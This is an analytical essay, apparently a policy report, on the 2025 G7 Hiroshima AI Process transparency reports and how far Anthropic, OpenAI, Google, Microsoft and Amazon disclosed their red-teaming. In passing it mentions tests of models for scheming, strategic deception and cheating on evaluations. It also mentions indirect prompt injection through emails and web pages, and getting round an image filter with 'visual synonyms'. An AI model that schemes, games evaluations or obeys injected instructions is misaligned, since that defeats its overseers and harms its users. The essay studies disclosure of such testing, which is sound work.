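The OECD had some reason to keep the questions general. The same form had to work for Microsoft and for a Korean preparatory school, and participation was voluntary, so a demand for failure rates might have driven companies away. The pilot participants had also asked for a shorter form. Yet the OECD could have kept the risk list as tick-boxes, which are quicker to complete than a text box. It could also have added a one-line question, "What did the tests find?", and a company could have replied that it had nothing it wanted to disclose.

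### Three checks and a brand

The Secretariat's three checks, on eligibility, completeness and working links, already applied to version 1, according to the OECD's rules for that version.

An organisation is eligible if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Eligibility does not depend on whether the organisation can build or test a model.

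The completeness check is also easy to pass. Bogen and colleagues found that several organisations had marked multiple questions "not applicable", and the OECD published their reports. That answer is sometimes accurate, for instance when an adviser has no model. But since nobody assesses the substance of the answers, a developer could also write "not applicable" under 1c and still pass.

A working link shows only that a page opens, and that page may contain a detailed account of a red-teaming exercise or a statement of company values. The company can also rewrite the page after the Secretariat has looked at it. If a report gives its answers mainly through links, those answers can therefore change without any edit to the report.

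In 2024, the G7 Italian Presidency proposed a brand to identify the organisations taking part. This became the HAIP brand, the name under which the OECD lists them. It shows only that an organisation has made a public commitment and filled in a form, not that it follows the code, that its systems are safe or that its answers are true. According to the disclaimer now on the OECD's list of reports, participation does not amount to compliance with other frameworks either.

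The brand may still have commercial value. In their handbook, Ema and colleagues tell companies that taking part can strengthen their credibility in procurement, and they present the absence of formal audits as an advantage for small firms. Both points are fair, but together they mean that a buyer may give weight to a listing because it looks official, even though the supplier obtained it without anyone examining its testing. Ema and colleagues are more careful in their advice to buyers, where they treat the reports as initial material for checking a supplier, to be followed by more detailed information.

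An organisation can lose its listing if it files no new report for more than a year, but it is unclear how strictly the OECD applies this rule. In November 2026 its list still included reports that two Japanese companies, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had filed in April 2025, and it showed nothing newer from either. The list may simply serve as an archive.

### An invented answer that passes every check

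In an invented example, a Toronto company called Maple Lantern sells a chatbot that helps pharmacists answer customers' questions. It answers question 1c in one sentence: "We take a rigorous, risk-based approach to testing, including red-teaming, to ensure that our systems are fit for release."

Maple Lantern passes if it fills in the other 38 boxes in the same style, because Canada belongs to the OECD, every box would contain an answer, and there would be no links that could fail. It can also tick the final box honestly, because almost any amount of testing might seem rigorous to the person who did it. The rule against untrue information would be very hard to apply to a claim that testing was rigorous.

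The sentence fails all six points of the checklist. "We" could mean forty specialists or the founder alone. The sentence mentions no outsiders, so there is no independence to judge. The word "release" suggests a purpose for the tests, but there is no date or checkpoint. "Risk-based" does not specify any risk, not even wrong doses, the obvious danger with a pharmacy chatbot. The sentence also includes no result or decision.

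Suppose Maple Lantern had instead written: "Before our March launch, four of our engineers and two outside pharmacists, whom we chose and paid, spent 60 hours trying to get unsafe dosage advice. They succeeded 11 times. We delayed the launch by three weeks, added a filter and tested again, and they succeeded once." That answer covers every point in under 50 words. It shows that the pharmacists were not very independent, and a reader might reasonably wonder about the one remaining failure. It doesn't tell an attacker how to get the unsafe advice, and it would hardly help a competitor. The Secretariat would treat both answers the same way, so a company would write the second only if it wanted to be understood or its customers asked for it.

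### Why sources count 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports

The OECD (2025) accepted reports on a rolling basis after the first deadline in April, so the total kept rising during the year, and each source gives the total at the time of its count. Readers can reconcile these figures using the dates on the OECD's list of reports.

| Date in 2025 | Total | Newly added | Where the total appears |
|---|---|---|---|
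| 23 April | 19 | The first 19 organisations | The OECD's announcement of the first reports |
| 28 May | 20 | TELUS Digital | The OECD's analysis of the reports |
| 18 November | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | The study by Bogen and colleagues and the handbook by Ema and colleagues |
| 29 December | 25 | Infosys | The OECD's current page on the questionnaire |

The OECD's announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025), puts the number of participants at 19 but lists 20 names because Rakuten appears twice. The OECD's later summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, dates the first round to April 2025 and gives 20 participants, although the twentieth report arrived at the end of May. Amazon and 12 other companies pledged in February to take part. The other 12 had reported by 23 April, but Amazon's report is dated 31 October.

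The OECD's 2025 paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers only 20 of the 25 first-round reports, although the OECD's current page describes all 25 as "analysed" in it. The paper's statements about red-teaming are therefore not based on the reports from Amazon, Hitachi, Milestone, ABEJA and Infosys.

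## Anthropic's 2025 report: answers by reference

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025, the OECD's first deadline. The OECD's questions fill a good part of its 10 pages. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave 39 answers, and 32 of them only direct the reader elsewhere. Nearly all of these point to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a group of web pages about its safety practices. The OECD published these answers by reference, which its rules do not forbid.

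Anthropic answered question 1c, the main one on testing, with a reference: "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub", and added the menu path. It gave the identical sentence for 2b, on how tests inform action. It also named that section for 1f, on outside expertise, and named another, "Security During External Testing", for 2c, on secure environments. The copy dated 22 April that Anthropic (2025) filed on the OECD's earlier website has the same answers.

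The report itself contains a claim about test results only under 3a.iii. When asked which kinds of information its public documents contain, Anthropic replied, "All of the information listed is included in publicly available documentation."

Anthropic could have described its testing in the text boxes, as it did with other subjects. It described its staff training in two sentences under 4b and explained under 5a how users learn that they are talking to an AI.

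### Where the link under 1c led

Anthropic had opened the Hub's page on voluntary commitments in November 2024, after the OECD's pilot but before the final questionnaire came out. The page detailed 72 promises that the company had made over 16 months, according to *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024). The surviving text closest to April 2025 is a copy that Anthropic (2024) archived for January to June 2025. Its heading gives 19 November 2024 as the last update, but the text mentions a research project that began in February 2025, so somebody edited it after the November date.

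The section on risk assessments lists red-teaming third among nine techniques that Anthropic "may employ". Anthropic writes that it uses internal and external red teams to look for weaknesses and possible misuse, such as deception, jailbreaking, fraud and incitement to violence. Under external evaluations it names the British and American government institutes for AI safety and METR, an independent evaluator. These details are useful, but the section contains no test results or decisions, and much of the rest is boilerplate. The company says it runs evaluations "at defined intervals" but doesn't say what they are, and almost any developer could write that it does "thorough testing to identify potential risks" before each release.

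The section named under 2c is more concrete. It explains how Anthropic secures its tests, but not when it does so. The company runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure. External testers reach the model through an API (a connection for software), with settings that stop the content from being stored.

### What the system card disclosed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was Anthropic's most recent model when the company filed the report. The report links to the model's 43-page system card under 2e, on copyright, and 3a, on public documentation. The answers about how Anthropic tests its models don't mention the card, although it is the best source on that subject.

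Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* names the model's testers. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team measured the model's dangerous abilities, and a second internal team criticised its findings. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days probing whether the model would help someone develop a biological weapon. The American and British institutes tested the model before release under voluntary agreements. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has a standing partnership with Anthropic to examine its models for nuclear and radiological risks.

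Anthropic tested six versions of the model, from an early snapshot to the one it released. Two lacked the usual safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. Besides weapons, the tests covered cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, child safety, bias, self-harm, influence operations and the model's use of a computer. These include most of the risks on the G7's list, and the main gaps are chain reactions and whether the model could copy itself. Anthropic also discloses that it ran no chemical weapons tests of its own, because it gives priority to biology.

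The card describes the results of Deloitte's red-teaming without figures. The experts found that the model was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still made critical errors that would have prevented success in the real world. Anthropic doesn't say how many experts took part, how many hours they worked or how many errors they saw. Most of the card's figures come from other kinds of test.

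In one trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Participants from an outside firm, Sepal, averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to a 2.8-fold improvement, and put the actual improvement at about 2.1-fold. Even the best plan by someone using the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Instead of repeating the trial on the final model, Anthropic checked that the model's automated test scores were in line with those of earlier versions.

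The closest thing to a red-teaming score comes from 176 tasks in which text on a web page or in an email is meant to trick the model into harming its user. These attacks failed 88% of the time with Anthropic's defences on, and 74% of the time without them.

The card also describes the company's decisions. An early version was too willing to answer ambiguous questions about children, so the fine-tuning team changed later versions. The chief executive and the officer in charge of Anthropic's safety policy approved the final model for release under ASL-2, the second level on the company's scale of safeguards. They also sped up work on filters, and the company warned that its next model might well need the third level. In May 2025 Anthropic applied that level to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. Some outside red-teamers had found Claude Opus 4 qualitatively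 different from any model they had tested before.

However, Anthropic leaves some thresholds and results on weapons out of the card because it considers them sensitive, and it publishes none of the NNSA's results. It says that the two government institutes' tests informed its decision, but not what the tests found. The claim under 3a.iii is still defensible, because the OECD asked about kinds of information and the card has some of each main kind. But a reader could easily take "all of the information" to mean all of the results. Anthropic had good reasons to keep weapons data private, but it could have made the answer accurate on either reading by briefly mentioning the exception.

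### The report scored twice

The table applies the six-point checklist first to the report's text alone, then to the report together with the Hub and the system card.

| Question | Report alone | With the linked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | No answer | Answered: named internal teams and outside bodies, though not how many people |
| How independent are they? | No answer | Partly: the institutes' agreements are voluntary and Deloitte had a version without safeguards, but there is nothing on who chose or paid the outsiders |
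| When do they test? | No answer | Answered: six versions, during training and before release |
| For which risks? | No answer | Answered, except for self-copying and chain reactions |
| With what results? | A claim that they are public | Partly: many figures, but little from the red-teaming itself, and some weapons results withheld |
| What did the developer decide? | No answer | Answered: a reworked early version, a release under ASL-2 and faster work on filters |

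The report alone covers none of the six points. With the linked documents, it covers four and part of the other two, so what a reader finds depends on which links they follow. Someone who follows only the link under 1c finds three outside evaluators and a few risks, and may not learn that the card exists.

### What speaks for a link

The linked documents contain far more detail than any company would type into a text box. For example, the card gives half a page to the uplift trial, including its method, threshold and scores. A summary would have left out most of this detail, and a company summarising its own tests may be tempted to keep only the flattering parts.

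Links also save work, which was one of the G7's aims. After the pilot, the G7 Italian Presidency planned to compare existing reporting schemes "to prevent duplication", and many pilot participants had asked to be allowed to use links. Anthropic's Hub page already covered eight sets of commitments, including the G7 code, a White House pledge and an accord on elections. Writing a separate account of the same red-teaming for each would have been tedious and added little.

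A single source is also easier to keep correct. When the British and American institutes changed their names in 2025, Anthropic could update the names in one place. If it had copied the old names into eight reports, some of the reports would probably still use them.

These are good arguments for including links, but not for leaving out the answer. Anthropic could have written under 1c: "Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, we tested six versions. Deloitte's experts spent three days seeking help with biological weapons and found critical errors in the model's advice. An early version was too willing to answer ambiguous questions about children, so we retrained it. We withhold some weapons results. Details are in our system card." That answer is under 60 words, uses only facts the company had already published, and still links to the rest.

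### Has the page changed?

Companies can rewrite the pages their reports link to, so a report dated April 2025 may no longer show what the company reported that month. Anthropic's archives let readers check for some of these changes, because they include a version of the Hub page from 28 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) that can be compared with the live page, last updated on 23 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

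| Passage | January to June 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | "both internal and external red teaming" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Outside evaluators | "We work with independent organizations" | "We have worked with a variety of independent organizations" | As in August |
| Tests of the usage policy | "in-depth, qualitative testing" | "in-depth testing" | "in-depth testing with external experts" |
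| Rewards for reported flaws | Two private programmes | Private programmes, number not given | Programmes, no longer described as private |
| Section named under 2c | "Security During External Testing" | "Cybersecurity During External Testing" | As in August |

The objection is weak for red-teaming itself, since that entry is the same word for word, partly because it was too general to go out of date easily. The entries around it did change, some within about four months of the report. The new wording "We have worked with" no longer implies that the work continues, although Anthropic may have meant nothing by the change of tense. The mention of external experts in the 2026 text could also mislead readers who follow the 2025 report's link today. They might think Anthropic described that practice in April 2025, when the company added it to this entry later.

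The Hub's Model Report has changed much more. Anthropic referred to it three times in its OECD report, including for the results of its bias tests. The version dated 2 October 2026 opens with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not exist in 2025, and the summary for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at the end, marked as retired (Anthropic, 2026). The system card is a better record because it describes one model at one time.

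Anthropic deserves credit for keeping half-yearly archives, which the OECD doesn't require, but they only partly solve the problem. The OECD report links to the live page, so a reader has to know that the archives exist, find them at the foot of that page and guess which text was online in April.

### What a reader cannot do with a link

Even if the pages never changed, the links would defeat one purpose of the questionnaire. In *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the OECD promises "transparent, comparable information" about how companies manage risk. Anthropic's answer to question 1c is a link to a page organised around its own policies, so readers have to work out which parts of the page correspond to what another company wrote in its answer. Anthropic was a member of the OECD's task force and had every opportunity to know what the answers were meant to be used for.

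It can also be hard to tell which passage is meant to answer the question. The section that Anthropic names under 2b doesn't cover how tests lead to action. A good answer appeared much further down the same Hub page, under the heading "Image-Based Sexual Abuse", where Anthropic wrote that it had used feedback from child safety experts at Thorn, a nonprofit, to update its filters, usage policy and models. Anthropic didn't refer to this passage in any of its answers about testing.

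Question 2g asks, among other things, whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A one-word answer would have been enough for this part, but Anthropic instead named two parts of the Hub, one with "Insider Threat Safeguards" in its title. In the archived copy, neither part mentions such a programme. Anthropic may well have had one, but readers can't tell from the report or the archived page.

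## OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in 2025: answers written out

Unlike Anthropic, whose report consisted mainly of links, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon described their testing in the text boxes. Their reports run to 30, 28, 60 and 23 pages, according to Bogen and colleagues. All four have the same title as Anthropic's, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). OpenAI and Microsoft filed on the OECD's first deadline, 15 April 2025, and Google followed three days later. Amazon filed on 31 October, too late for the OECD's analysis of the first reports. (A PDF copy of Amazon's report has the date 4 November.)

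These reports give more information about the testers than the text of Anthropic's report does, but none of the four companies states how often its red team's attacks succeeded. Only Microsoft describes specific products to which it added safeguards after red-teaming, and it does so in its answer to a question about staff training.

### OpenAI's hundred testers

OpenAI's report is most specific under question 1c, on how the company tests its models, where OpenAI writes that "before launching GPT-4o we worked with more than 100 external red teamers". GPT-4o, released in 2024, handles speech and images as well as text. The testers came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. For several months before the launch, they had access to successive versions of the model whose safeguards were at different stages of completion.

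OpenAI uses both human and automated attacks. It draws on cybersecurity firms and on its Red Teaming Network, a standing group of outside experts in many fields. It also names four outside assessors: the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, and Apollo, a research group. Apollo tested the reasoning model o1 for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. METR tested how well o1 could work by itself and do AI research. OpenAI links to the system card with their findings.

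OpenAI's answers leave out what the hundred testers looked for, what they found and whether the company changed anything as a result. They also leave out which models and risks the two government institutes examined. Under 1b, OpenAI lists chemical, biological and cyber risks and "model autonomy" as subjects of its evaluations, but it doesn't say which of them the red-teamers covered.

OpenAI answered "Yes" to 1f, on independent outside expertise, and referred back to 1c. There it calls METR and Apollo "independent", but it doesn't explain who chose or paid any of the outsiders, or who decided what they could publish.

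Under 2b, on how tests lead to action, OpenAI writes that its red-teamers' findings "often lead to downstream mitigation efforts", such as retraining or a new safeguard in the product. This is boilerplate that would apply to any developer that has fixed a fault. OpenAI adds that staff document the results and set priorities by impact and feasibility. It doesn't describe any finding that changed or delayed a release.

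OpenAI is clearer about when it tests, although the OECD had dropped its question about checkpoints. Under 2a, it describes a first risk assessment before development, repeated tests during development, safety evaluations before deployment, and further evaluations after release. It also mentions, in the same answer, "continuous adversarial red teaming" with a firm called SpecterOps. This is red-teaming in the older, cybersecurity sense, in which the firm simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate and cloud systems. A reader searching the report for the term could easily mistake it for a test of the models.

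Under 3a.iii, OpenAI names eight models and products that have system cards, and links to 12 cards and addenda at the end of the section, instead of going through the OECD's list of kinds of published information. This is more useful than a plain yes, because readers can open the cards and notice if a model has none. OpenAI says it "typically" publishes a card when a release advances the frontier or brings new risks, so the company decides which releases need one, as the code allows.

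### Google's unnamed outsiders

Google says its evaluations mainly measure risks it already knows about, while its red-teamers also look for unknown ones. It describes two internal teams. The AI Red Team imitates real attackers, using intelligence about current threats, and recommends improvements. The Content Adversarial Red Team looks for weaknesses before products launch.

Google's red-teaming is partly manual and partly automated. Its human red-teamers use internal AI tools to try more attacks than they could by themselves. Google also trains AI agents to find flaws in other AI systems, drawing on its work on game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. It has used these agents to study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email.

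For outside red-teaming, Google lists research grants, challenges, rewards for reported flaws, and hacking events such as DEF CON. The code treats contests and bounties as measures for after release, and there is little in this list about who red-teams a Gemini model before release.

Google's answer to 1f is better. Google reports that "external groups, including domain experts and a government body, designed their own methodology" for testing Gemini 1.5, though it doesn't specify whether this happened before or after release. Some groups worked full-time and others for one or two days a week. Some probed the model by hand and described what they saw, while others built automatic tests and reported figures. Outsiders who design their own tests are more independent than those who follow the developer's instructions, and none of the other three companies' reports describes outsiders designing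 the tests.

But Google doesn't name the groups or the subject they tested. The government body was probably the British institute, since Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given it earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. The example was also out of date, since Google discusses Gemini 2.0 elsewhere in the report and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available by then.

Google's answer to 2b is its weakest answer on testing. It includes the sentence "This end-to-end approach enables advanced AI experiences that put safety first." The rest is general statements about rigorous testing, a passage repeated from 1c and a reference back to 1c. Google doesn't explain there how a test result leads to a change.

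Other answers partly fill the gap. Google writes that test results help inform launch decisions and that a council at Google DeepMind, its AI research division, reviews data on each model's performance. For severe risks it runs "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold meant to leave a margin before a model becomes dangerous, but it gives no figure for the threshold. It comes closest to describing a particular decision when it says it released Gemini 2.0 gradually, through trusted testers and in selected countries. It attributes this caution to the complexity of a model that produces several kinds of output, and doesn't mention any test finding.

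Google replied to 3a.iii that the results of red-teaming and other tests "can be found in technical reports and model cards". (A model card serves much the same purpose as a system card.) Nine days earlier, Fortune had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the magazine that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration, and again when it pledged to follow the G7 code. Google's spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether the American or British institute had tested the model.

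Fortune's article doesn't show whether the card was still missing when Google filed its report on 18 April. Google's answer is too vague, because it would fit a company that publishes its cards two months late as well as one that publishes them on launch day. If Google had listed its models and their cards, as OpenAI did, readers could have checked.

### Microsoft's answers under the wrong question

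Under 1c, Microsoft describes three methods that build on each other. In manual red-teaming, people probe a product. In automated red-teaming, software tries many variations of the attacks that people wrote. In what Microsoft calls systematic measurement, one AI model simulates a hostile user and another judges the product's responses. Staff compare the second model's judgements with those of human reviewers and adjust that model's instructions.

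Microsoft also explains how it divides the manual work. Its AI Red Team, founded in 2018 and separate from the product teams, attacks the models and products the company considers high-risk. Other products are generally red-teamed by the people who built them, and the company reviews their work before launch. None of the other three companies is as clear about who tests what. Letting some developers look for faults in their own work is a reasonable way to ration specialists, but it depends heavily on who assigns the risk levels.

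The automated tool Microsoft describes is PyRIT, which it released free of charge in February 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published three months before the OECD report, explains why Microsoft's red team needed such a tool. The number of products had grown, and the newer ones included agents with access to outside tools, so fully manual testing had become impractical. Under 1c, Microsoft doesn't mention this difficulty or how many products its red team had tested.

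Microsoft's answer to question 1f opens with a generic sentence: "Microsoft leverages independent external expertise in conducting tests in multiple ways." Microsoft names no outside tester in the answer. Some of the outsiders write prompts for test sets, advise on how to define a risk, or help with translation, which is useful work but may never involve attacking a model. Microsoft says that qualified outsiders take part in evaluations of its most capable models "as appropriate", but doesn't say how often they have done so.

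Microsoft's answer to 2b is mostly about improving its measurements. For example, it transcribes a product's speech so that tests designed for text can score it. This action improves the test but doesn't change the product.

Under 4b, where the OECD asks about staff training, Microsoft gives an answer that belongs under 2b. It describes how it tested Copilot Voice, the spoken version of its chatbot, before launching it in autumn 2024. Internal and external red teams attacked both GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that the product runs on, and the finished application, with and without extra safeguards. The product team used the findings to design larger, partly automated tests for risks such as imitating a real person's voice. It then built a mechanism to "block voice outputs from the system that diverge significantly" from the voices users can choose.

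This account covers the testers, the versions they attacked, the risk and the decision. Microsoft leaves out how often the model imitated someone, which outside firms took part and whether the work delayed the launch. Even so, the account is the best example in the four reports of red-teaming that led to a change.

The other case in that answer is Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The main danger is that the draft includes a finding the radiologist didn't make or omits one they did. After red-teaming the tool, the team developed a way to measure such errors. It left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve every draft before it enters a patient's record. Microsoft reports that over 100 radiologists generated 40,000 reports in a private trial, and that radiologists accepted half the drafts unchanged by the end of a later public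 trial. These figures measure how much radiologists liked the drafts, not how often the red team made the tool fail.

Microsoft doesn't say how typical the two products are. Its staff referred 396 sensitive uses of AI for special review in 2024, and the company chose which of them to write about.

These cases are probably in odd places because Microsoft pasted in passages from another document, likely its own annual report on responsible AI, which it planned to publish the following month. One answer refers to "Section 5D", which doesn't exist in the OECD's form, and another to a "Measurement section earlier in this report", which doesn't exist either. The reuse also partly explains why the report is 60 pages long. Anyone who compares companies question by question will miss the best evidence.

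In its answer to question 3a.iii, Microsoft lists many kinds of publication, including 40 "Transparency Notes" on its services since 2019 and a model card for Phi-4, one of its small models. It doesn't specify which of them contain red-teaming results, although the OECD had asked this. It is more open about the weaknesses of tests in general, and concedes under 1e that methods for evaluating generative AI are immature and that many popular benchmarks don't translate well to real-world settings.

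### Amazon names its testers under 2h

Amazon's report covers only Nova, its own family of models. Under 1c, Amazon lists manual, automated and third-party red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, fairness and truthfulness. It says specialised firms and academics red-team the models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It combines this with benchmarks and with uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

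Part of this answer also seems to come from an Amazon service card, which is product documentation for customers. In its report to the OECD, Amazon writes, "In this service card, we provide an overview of our methodology".

Amazon names the specialised firms under 2h, on how the company deals with vulnerabilities and emerging risks. For its Nova Premier model, it cites "independent verification from specialized firms like Nemesys Insights for CBRN assessments and METR" for tests of automated AI research. It doesn't say who paid the two organisations, what access they had or whether they could publish. Under 1f, where one would expect the names, Amazon refers to its earlier answers and lists industry forums, research grants and a "red teaming network" without names.

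Amazon answers the question of timing well under 1b. It evaluates its models during training, before release, and before any major update that could make them much more capable. This commitment is more definite than "regularly", although Amazon decides which updates are major.

Amazon answers 2b mostly by reference, with one sentence and a citation of its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a policy document it also cites in many other answers. Amazon writes that its tests "provide actionable insights that directly inform the implementation of specific safeguards and controls", but it doesn't name any insight, safeguard or control.

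Amazon answers question 3a by pointing to its service cards, its technical reports and an evaluation of Nova Premier that covers CBRN risks, cyberattacks and automated AI research, rather than addressing each part of the question. The closest thing to a result in the OECD report itself is a remark under 2h that such assessments help models "remain within defined safety thresholds". Amazon's answers on results and decisions are no more specific than those of the other three companies, although it had six months longer and could have read 20 published reports before filing its own.

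### Four companies on the six-point checklist

The table covers only what each company wrote in its OECD report, without the documents behind the links.

| Question | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Over 100 outsiders for GPT-4o; METR, Apollo and two government institutes; little about its own staff | Two named internal teams; unnamed outsiders | AI Red Team for high-risk products, usually the developers for others; unnamed outsiders | Nemesys Insights and METR; no named internal team |
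| How independent are they? | Partly: what access the GPT-4o testers had | Partly: outsiders designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5 | Partly: the AI Red Team is separate from product teams; little about outsiders | Only the word "independent" |
| When do they test? | From before development until after release | Before and after product launches | Before release, and later for events such as elections | During training, before release and before major updates |
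| For which risks? | Several, but not matched to the red-teaming | Mainly security for one team; otherwise not matched | Security and "responsible AI"; voice imitation and medical errors in the two cases | CBRN, safety, security, privacy, fairness and truthfulness |
| With what results? | None; links to system cards | None; mentions reports and model cards | None from red-teaming | A general remark about thresholds; mentions a separate evaluation |
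| What did the company decide? | No particular case | No case tied to a finding | New safeguards for two products | No particular case |

All four companies answer the question about timing, at least in general terms, and say something about who does the testing. The OECD also asked how tests inform action, but only Microsoft gave an example. They say the least about results, which the OECD hadn't asked for.

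The four companies cover the G7's seven risk areas unevenly. All of them mention cyberattacks among the dangers they evaluate. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon also mention weapons, but Google names none in its answers to 1c and 1f. Only Google lists "self-proliferation", which matches the G7's worry about models that copy themselves. The closest risks the others list are autonomy (OpenAI and Microsoft) and automated AI research (Amazon). All four cover some harms to individuals, such as bias, privacy breaches or harm to children.

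For democratic values, Google tests how persuasive its models are, and Microsoft measures whether its products generate critical information about elections, such as where to vote. The clearest example of testing for health and safety is Microsoft's testing of its radiology tool. None of the four mentions chain reactions in its answers about testing. The companies had little reason to go through the G7's list of risks, since the OECD had removed it from the form. A company that says it evaluates a risk also may not have had a red team attack the model in that area, because it could have used only a benchmark.

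### What OpenAI had published by April 2025

OpenAI's report is the easiest of the four to compare with other evidence, because the company has described its external testing several times. Two of these accounts are older than the report, so OpenAI could have used anything in them.

Five months earlier, four OpenAI employees had described a campaign step by step in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's staff first decide which risks matter most, and the outside experts may then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4 the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and a tendency to seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3 they included disinformation and bias. OpenAI then recruits people with suitable knowledge, chooses which versions of the model they get, and gives them instructions and a format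 for recording what they find. A typical record includes the prompt, the model's output, the type of risk and a rating of its severity.

Ahmad and colleagues also explain why it matters which version testers attack. Testers can discover a model's capabilities by attacking an early version without safeguards, but some of their findings will be obsolete by release. If they attack the finished product instead, they see what users will see, but any fault they find may already have reached the public. In the OECD report, OpenAI says GPT-4o's testers had versions from different stages. It doesn't say how it chose the testers and their tasks, which would have helped readers judge the testers' independence.

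It also leaves out findings that its staff had already published. Some red-teamers had found that they could get around DALL-E's ban on sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release, and could have answered 2b with this case in one sentence. Testers of GPT-4o had found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used GPT-4o as its main example under 1c and gave the number of testers, their languages and their countries, but left out this finding. Microsoft, which built Copilot Voice on the same model, did describe the risk of imitated voices and its own filter.

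The same four employees suggested details that a developer might disclose about a red-teaming exercise, such as which versions people tested and when, the categories of risk, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. Their list is close to the six-point checklist, with independence as the main omission. OpenAI had already disclosed such details in several system cards when it filled in the OECD's form.

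The other early account is OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which the company issued in February 2025 before a summit on AI in Paris. It is more precise about the government institutes, which had evaluated the capabilities of o1 and an earlier preview of it. It also mentions that OpenAI had tested its models in public jailbreak contests, and that a committee of OpenAI's board can delay the release of a major model until safety concerns are resolved. The OECD report, which came two months later, says only that this committee "has oversight" of risk management decisions. It leaves out the power to stop a launch, which is among the most relevant facts for a reader who wants to know what testing can lead to.

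### The terms that outside testers accept

The largest gap in OpenAI's report is on independence. Two later sources supply most of the missing information, and both contain facts that were probably true by April 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, surveyed AI companies in 2025. Asked about outside tests of its model o3, OpenAI began with a sentence nearly identical to one in its OECD report, about working with two government institutes and independent labs "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". But the survey also had follow-up questions with fixed options, and OpenAI's answers to those were much more informative.

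OpenAI named the risks that each outsider had examined in o3:

- The American institute tested cyber and biological capabilities.
- The British institute tested cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and autonomy, as well as an early version of the safeguards.
- METR measured how well the model could act by itself, and whether it cheated to get a better score.
- Pattern Labs, a security firm, tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
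- Apollo tested for scheming and strategic deception.

Some of these evaluators had a version of the model without safety filters or training to refuse harmful requests. The longest any of them had continuous access was between two and three weeks. OpenAI gave them higher query limits than ordinary customers have, but did not remove the limits. In some cases it had paid private consultants, and their payment did not depend on what they found.

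OpenAI said that after a release, evaluators can test the public model and publish whatever they like. Results from before the release fall under a non-disclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval to be published. OpenAI and the evaluators agree on the excerpts that go into a system card, but OpenAI has the "final say".

The answers differ from those in the OECD report partly because the questions were different. The OECD asked how companies use outside expertise, and OpenAI could answer by referring to 1c. The Future of Life Institute asked who could publish what and offered a list of options, which left less room for a general statement. The list also made it easy to give an unflattering answer. xAI, another American developer, chose the option that it had commissioned no such test.

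OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the day after it filed with the OECD, so the outside tests before release must have taken place by then. The company had a good reason not to discuss an unreleased model, but it could have described the usual terms on payment, access and publication without mentioning o3.

The other source is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a post of 19 November. OpenAI describes three kinds of outside assessment there and distinguishes them from red-teaming, whose purpose it defines as stress-testing particular safeguards:

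- **Independent evaluations.** An outside lab applies its own methods to an early version of a model.
- **Methodology reviews.** Outsiders examine how OpenAI ran a test that is too expensive for them to repeat. Their comments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, led OpenAI to change the final procedure.
- **Expert probing.** Specialists try realistic tasks and rate the model's help. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts judged how much a version that refuses nothing could help a novice.

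Much of this work would count as red-teaming under the definition used for reading these reports, which includes probing for dangerous abilities. In April, OpenAI itself had listed METR and Apollo under a question about red-teaming. A company can make its programme look larger or smaller without changing it by using the broader meaning in one document and the narrower one in another.

The post also gives the terms for outside assessors. OpenAI offers all of them payment, either in money or as free use of its models, and some decline it. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. This practice is older than the OECD report. OpenAI says it reviewed Apollo's account of its o1 tests, for example, which are the tests OpenAI cited under 1c.

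OpenAI added excerpts from its contracts. An assessor may use its work for research and academic publication only after submitting it to OpenAI and getting written approval. Another clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential. If the contracts in force in April 2025 had the same clause, only OpenAI, and not the assessor, was free to publish the terms that OpenAI left out of its report.

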